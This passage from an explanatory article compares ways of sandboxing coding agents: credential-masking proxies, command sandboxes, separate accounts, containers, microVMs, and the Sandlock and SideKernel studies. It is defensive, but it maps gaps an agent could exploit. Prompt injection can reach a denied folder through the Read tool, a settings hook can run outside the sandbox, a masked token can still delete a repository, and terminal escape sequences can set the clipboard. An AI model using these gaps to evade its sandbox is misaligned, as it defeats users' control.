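Masking works only for programs that use the proxy. Most database drivers don't, so they cannot connect from inside the sandbox, even with the real password. The usual fix is to run the database command outside the sandbox, where `mask` and `deny` do not apply and the command may receive the real `PGPASSWORD`.

Anthropic says GitHub's command-line tool may also fail to verify encrypted connections inside the sandbox on a Mac. If the user runs the tool outside the sandbox instead, masking `GH_TOKEN` no longer provides much protection.

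The proxy handles requests to Amazon's cloud differently because programs use the secret key to sign the contents of each request and don't send the key itself, so the request contains no secret for the proxy to replace. The proxy detects the placeholder for the access key's identifier and signs the whole request again with the real key. This works only if the user masks both the identifier and the secret. If only the secret is masked, the proxy doesn't replace the incorrect signature, and Amazon rejects the request. Streaming uploads and links that a program has signed in advance also fail, because the proxy can't sign them again.

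Claude Code can also mask secrets in files, but only on Linux and WSL2; on macOS it blocks the whole file. The user can supply a pattern that identifies the secret part of a file, so that programs can still read the rest. If the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code on Linux leaves the file readable by default. A small change in the file's format could then expose the secret, so a user who expects the file to contain one should choose the option that blocks the file instead.

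A proxy that holds credentials is also an attractive target, and in late 2026 Docker Sandboxes had a flaw that put credentials at risk.

As with any credential that a proxy adds, a command can still misuse a masked token, for example to delete a repository. The token should therefore cover only the repositories and actions the task needs.

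## Does a separate account, container or virtual machine solve the problem?

A container or virtual machine cuts an agent off from most of what the user's session exposes, but users often reconnect some of those features because the agent needs them to work. Lighter arrangements leave more of the features connected, and a sandbox around shell commands leaves part of the agent program unrestricted.

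The table gives the usual defaults on Linux, using Claude Code's sandbox as the example for commands and ai-jail for the whole agent program.

| Arrangement | Terminal | Display | Clipboard | Local sockets | Variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox around commands | Depends on the sandbox | Cut off if the socket filter is present | Same as the display | Cut off if the socket filter is present | Kept |
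| Sandbox around the agent program | Separate | Cut off | Cut off | Cut off | A short list kept |
| Separate account | May be shared | Cut off | Cut off | User's own cut off; Docker depends on group membership | Mostly removed by `sudo` |
| Container | Separate | Cut off | Cut off | Cut off | Cut off |
| Virtual machine | Separate | Cut off | Cut off | Cut off | Cut off |

If the user runs the agent from a terminal window, the agent's output reaches that window under all five arrangements. Even a control sequence printed inside a virtual machine can therefore set the user's clipboard, if the terminal permits this and no other program filters the output first.

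Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* warns that, in every arrangement, an agent with network access can leak whatever it can read, and an agent that can write to the project folder can change the code there. Isolation also doesn't change what the agent program sends to the model.

### What a command sandbox leaves out

Claude Code's command sandbox, which is off by default, leaves out Claude's file and web tools as well as hooks and local tool servers.

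The file tools don't start other programs, so a malicious package cannot use them directly, but a prompt injection can cause the model to open a file with them. If the user lists a private folder under the sandbox's `denyRead` setting, commands cannot read the folder, but Claude's Read tool still can. The sandbox's list of allowed domains also doesn't restrict the tool that fetches web pages. A permission rule against reading the folder is the better choice, because Claude Code applies it to the Read tool and also adds it to the sandbox's restrictions.

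Hooks and local tool servers can use the display, the key agent and every variable that Claude Code passes them. A May 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Sandboxing* documentation listed only the file tools and computer use as exceptions to the sandbox. The current text adds hooks, local tool servers and several helpers, including the command that fills in the status line. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* says the most common mistake is to assume that the built-in sandbox restricts everything.

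Other products sandbox different parts of the agent. OpenClaw also leaves its sandbox off by default and keeps its main process on the host, but its tools for reading and editing files run inside the sandbox when the user turns it on.

Anthropic's sandbox runtime can enclose the whole Claude Code process, but it is still a research preview. Claude Code needs to write to its own settings folder, and Anthropic warns that a session with this access could add a hook that runs the next time the user starts Claude Code without the sandbox. The user has to block writes to the risky files in that folder. On Linux, the runtime's list of protected project files is set at startup, so it doesn't protect the Git hooks of a repository that the agent downloads later.

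### A separate account

Unix file permissions were designed to protect accounts from each other, so an agent with its own account cannot access the user's private keys, X11 cookie or ssh-agent socket. It also cannot access the user's project until someone grants it permission.

On Windows, Codex runs commands under accounts separate from the user's. Wiesen explains that its set-up creates two, one with network access and one without, and that Codex uses whichever is appropriate. An earlier design ran commands under the user's account and set environment variables to send network traffic to a dead address, but any program could ignore those variables. Windows Firewall could block an account, but it could not block only the restricted processes of a user who was also running ordinary programs.

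An administrator must approve the set-up of Codex's separate Windows accounts. Windows stops one account from reading another's profile folder, but Codex's commands are meant to read whatever the user can, so the set-up gives the new accounts read access to the user's profile. The separate accounts therefore do much more to prevent changes and network connections than to keep files secret. OpenAI prefers this mode but offers a weaker fallback that doesn't use separate accounts.

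### Containers and virtual machines

A container starts with its own filesystem, process list and environment variables. It can't reach the user's display, clipboard or key agent unless it is given access, though some editors forward the key agent automatically. Anthropic publishes an example container for Claude Code with a firewall that blocks connections to unapproved destinations.

A virtual machine has the same separation and its own kernel. Docker Sandboxes use a microVM, a small virtual machine that starts quickly. According to the University of Cambridge guide, attackers have escaped from containers through kernel flaws, whereas an attacker in a microVM must first break out of the hardware virtualization.

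Each Docker Sandbox also contains its own Docker daemon. An agent can build and run containers there without access to the host's Docker socket, which would be one of the most dangerous exceptions to make. When the user signs in to Claude from inside the sandbox, the login token stays on the host.

Virtual machines don't suit every task. OpenAI considered Windows Sandbox, Microsoft's disposable virtual machine, but wanted Codex to work directly with the user's own files and tools. Windows Home also doesn't include Windows Sandbox. On a Mac, an agent in a Linux virtual machine can't test a native Mac application.

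### ai-jail's defaults

ai-jail runs the whole agent program in a sandbox with a new, empty home folder. According to ai-jail's documentation, the following features are among those that stay off until the user requests them:

- The Wayland display, which lets the agent open windows.
- X11, which has a separate option because it permits keylogging and screenshots.
- Unfiltered terminal output, which exposes the terminal's clipboard and query functions.
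- The full environment, including every secret in the user's shell.
- The agent's own login, which any program in the sandbox could then use.
- The user's SSH files and key agent.
- The user's service manager, which can start programs outside the sandbox.
- The Docker socket, which is equivalent to giving the agent root on the host.

Network access is off too, so even an ordinary session with a model on a company's servers needs an exception.

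ai-jail reached these defaults only recently. It used to share the Docker socket automatically, until a user reported the danger in July 2026 and ai-jail's developer turned this off. The ai-jail release notes for version 1.18 then made the network, both kinds of display, unfiltered output and the agent's login optional as well. A default also has to work as described. ai-jail promised to block TIOCSTI on Linux, but the ai-jail notes for version 1.20.2 acknowledge that no test had checked this before.

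A project's own ai-jail file can tighten the sandbox but not loosen it, unless the user has marked the folder as trusted. That trust also covers any repository the user later downloads into the folder, so it is safer to mark individual projects as trusted.

### Reconnecting what isolation removed

People usually make exceptions to isolation for good reasons. A browser test needs a display, a Git push needs a credential, and a developer wants to paste an error message into the agent. How much access an exception gives depends on the service it exposes. A user may mount a Wayland socket and the Docker socket in the same way, but the Wayland socket lets a program open windows, while the Docker socket can give it control of the whole machine.

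Sharing a folder can also give the agent access to more than the user intended. On Linux, the directory that holds the Wayland socket often also holds the sockets for the session bus, the service manager and a key agent. ai-jail therefore shares only the Wayland socket when the user asks for a display.

"Read-only" access can be misleading too. ai-jail can share SSH files read-only, which stops an agent from changing them, but the agent can still copy any private key among them and request signatures from the key agent.

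Letting an agent read a shared clipboard carries different risks from letting it write to one, so each permission needs its own decision. A developer who only wants to show the agent screenshots does not need to give it write access, and could avoid sharing the clipboard by saving the screenshots in the project folder.

New tools can add sockets that an old list of exceptions doesn't cover. For example, Herdr manages several agents in terminal panes and can start commands on the host. ai-jail's documentation warns against sharing Herdr's control socket, even though sharing it would let Herdr show the agent's status more reliably.

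The user also needs to consider exceptions together, because exceptions that may be reasonable separately can be unsafe in combination. For example, an agent that can both read a folder of customer records and access the network can send those records out. Anthropic recommends checking that a new file permission or allowed domain does not undo a restriction elsewhere.

### Sandlock: fast isolation for individual commands

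A container takes noticeable time to start, which is a nuisance if an agent program creates one for every short command. Wang and Zheng (2026) present Sandlock, a Linux sandbox meant to avoid this delay without needing root. They assume that a command may run an attacker's code or process an attacker's data, but that the agent program, the host's kernel and Sandlock itself can be trusted. They recommend a microVM for hostile code on machines that several customers share.

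Sandlock has the kernel enforce every rule that can be set in advance, such as which folders a command may read. Some decisions depend on details that a seccomp filter can't read, such as the network address a program is trying to reach. For these, the kernel pauses the request and passes it to a supervisor, a process outside the sandbox. The supervisor copies the address, checks the copy and makes the connection itself, so the program can't substitute a different address after the check.

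Wang and Zheng tested their own system, Sandlock, on one six-core computer and call the results preliminary. A trivial command took about 6 milliseconds in Sandlock, roughly 5 more than without a sandbox, and about 44 times as long in Docker as in Sandlock. Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory, ran at its normal speed in Sandlock but at about 76% of it in Docker. When the supervisor had to handle network messages, the time for a round trip between two local programs rose from 20 to 55 microseconds. This increase is negligible compared with a call to a model, which takes at least a tenth of a second.

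The Docker result amounts to a delay of about a quarter of a second per command. An agent that ran 30 commands a minute would lose about eight seconds of each minute if every command started a new container. But if the whole agent runs in one container, the start-up delay happens only once, so the result is a weak argument against running it that way.

Sandlock passed all ten of its authors' security checks. These covered reading and writing files, network destinations, the separation of two stages of a task, and limits on memory and the number of processes. None tested the terminal, display, clipboard, key agent or inherited variables, so the results don't show whether Sandlock protects the rest of the user's session.

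There is also little evidence about which programs work under Sandlock. Python, Node.js, the build tool make and the test runner pytest worked once they had access to their temporary folders, but Wang and Zheng left a systematic study for later. Sandlock needs Linux 6.12 or newer, so it can't run on many research clusters.

Splitting a task into separate stages may be the most useful idea in the paper. A single sandbox can't prevent a leak if its task needs private data, text from strangers and network access all at once. Sandlock lets a developer split the task so that the stage reading the strangers' text has no network access. But the developer has to find a workable split, and a compromised stage can still pass misleading text to the next one.

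### SideKernel: a virtual machine that people might use

Isolation doesn't protect people who find it too much trouble to use. For *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) surveyed 80 people before building a microVM for Claude Code on Macs. Of the 68 who used coding agents, 26 were using a sandbox, 7 had stopped using one, and 35 had never tried one.

Of the 33 people with experience of sandboxes, 8 had trouble with ports or networking, 8 disliked having to set up their tools and logins again, and 7 found it hard or slow to share files. Nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulty.

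Prasakis treats the survey as informal and thinks sandbox use is probably lower in general, because the survey drew on professional and university contacts and a third of the agent users worked in security. But the survey may have undercounted sandbox use. Seven of the 35 people who said they had never used a sandbox also said that their agent's built-in one was sufficient, so some of them may have been using it without counting it. The published results don't show whether they had turned it on, so others may have been relying on a sandbox that was off.

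SideKernel's threat model treats the agent as an attacker with full control inside the virtual machine. The aim is to protect the Mac from the agent, and also to stop the agent from leaking data or attacking other computers. For convenience, SideKernel reconnects several things:

- The current project folder, which the agent can edit or delete.
- The clipboard, with text passing in both directions.
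- Network ports, which appear on the Mac as soon as a program in the virtual machine opens them.
- The user's Claude login, through a proxy that keeps the credentials out of the virtual machine after the first sign-in.

With Prasakis, the user must approve, on the Mac, any file the agent wants from outside the project. The ports open without approval, despite the accepted risk that a hostile agent could offer a malicious service through one. The user can block all network access except to Claude's servers, but cannot yet make exceptions for other sites. A `save` command keeps installed packages for later sandboxes, including any malicious ones.

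Prasakis compared five products using 23 yes-or-no tests, each checking for a particular built-in capability. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19, and Microsandbox, Shuru and SmolVM each passed 12. Prasakis developed SideKernel and ran the tests, but fixed the criteria beforehand and published them, so other people can check the scores.

The scores mostly measure convenience. SideKernel was the only product to pass the two clipboard tests, but a security reviewer might consider the same feature a weakness. The tests did not include escape attempts or speed measurements, and SideKernel has had no formal security review. Prasakis tried it only on Macs with M1 and M4 chips running one version of macOS. The results are therefore better evidence of what users want than of how well SideKernel's isolation works.

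### What the inconvenience buys

Light sandboxes are easy to start but tend to break individual tools. Claude Code's sandbox is incompatible with watchman, a program that detects file changes, so JavaScript tests that use it may hang until the user turns watchman off. Git can fail to switch branches if the switch would replace a file the sandbox protects. Git over SSH fails on macOS but works on Linux once the user allows the server. On recent versions of Ubuntu, an administrator has to change a security policy before the sandbox can start.

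Virtual machines largely avoid these problems because tools inside them run on an ordinary system. But the user has to install the tools, transfer settings and arrange access to ports, tasks that match the survey's main complaints. Anthropic rates the set-up effort as high for a virtual machine, medium for its example container and minimal for the command sandbox on a Mac. Much of this work happens once per project or team, and an organisation can give everyone the same prepared image.

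Weak isolation causes approval requests at least as much as strong isolation does. Without a sandbox, Claude Code has to ask about many commands, and Anthropic acknowledges that people pay less attention as they keep clicking "approve". Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* presents the command sandbox as a way to reduce these requests without having to manage a container. The user still has to decide whether to allow new network destinations and commands that fail in the sandbox and need to run outside it. Neither Sandlock's nor SideKernel's evaluation measured the number of approval requests or how carefully people read them.

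If the user turns off Claude Code's permission prompts, Anthropic recommends running the whole process in a container, a virtual machine or its sandbox runtime. A command sandbox alone is not enough because it does not cover hooks and tool servers. For an agent that installs packages overnight, setting up a virtual machine seems well worth an hour of work. A developer who stays at the keyboard and works on familiar code gets much of the benefit from a command sandbox if the socket filter is present and the developer has removed unneeded secrets from the environment.

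A command sandbox can also run inside a container or virtual machine. The container or virtual machine protects the user's computer, while the sandbox can keep commands from reaching the agent program's own login. Claude Code may need its weaker sandbox mode in an ordinary container, but usually not in a virtual machine.
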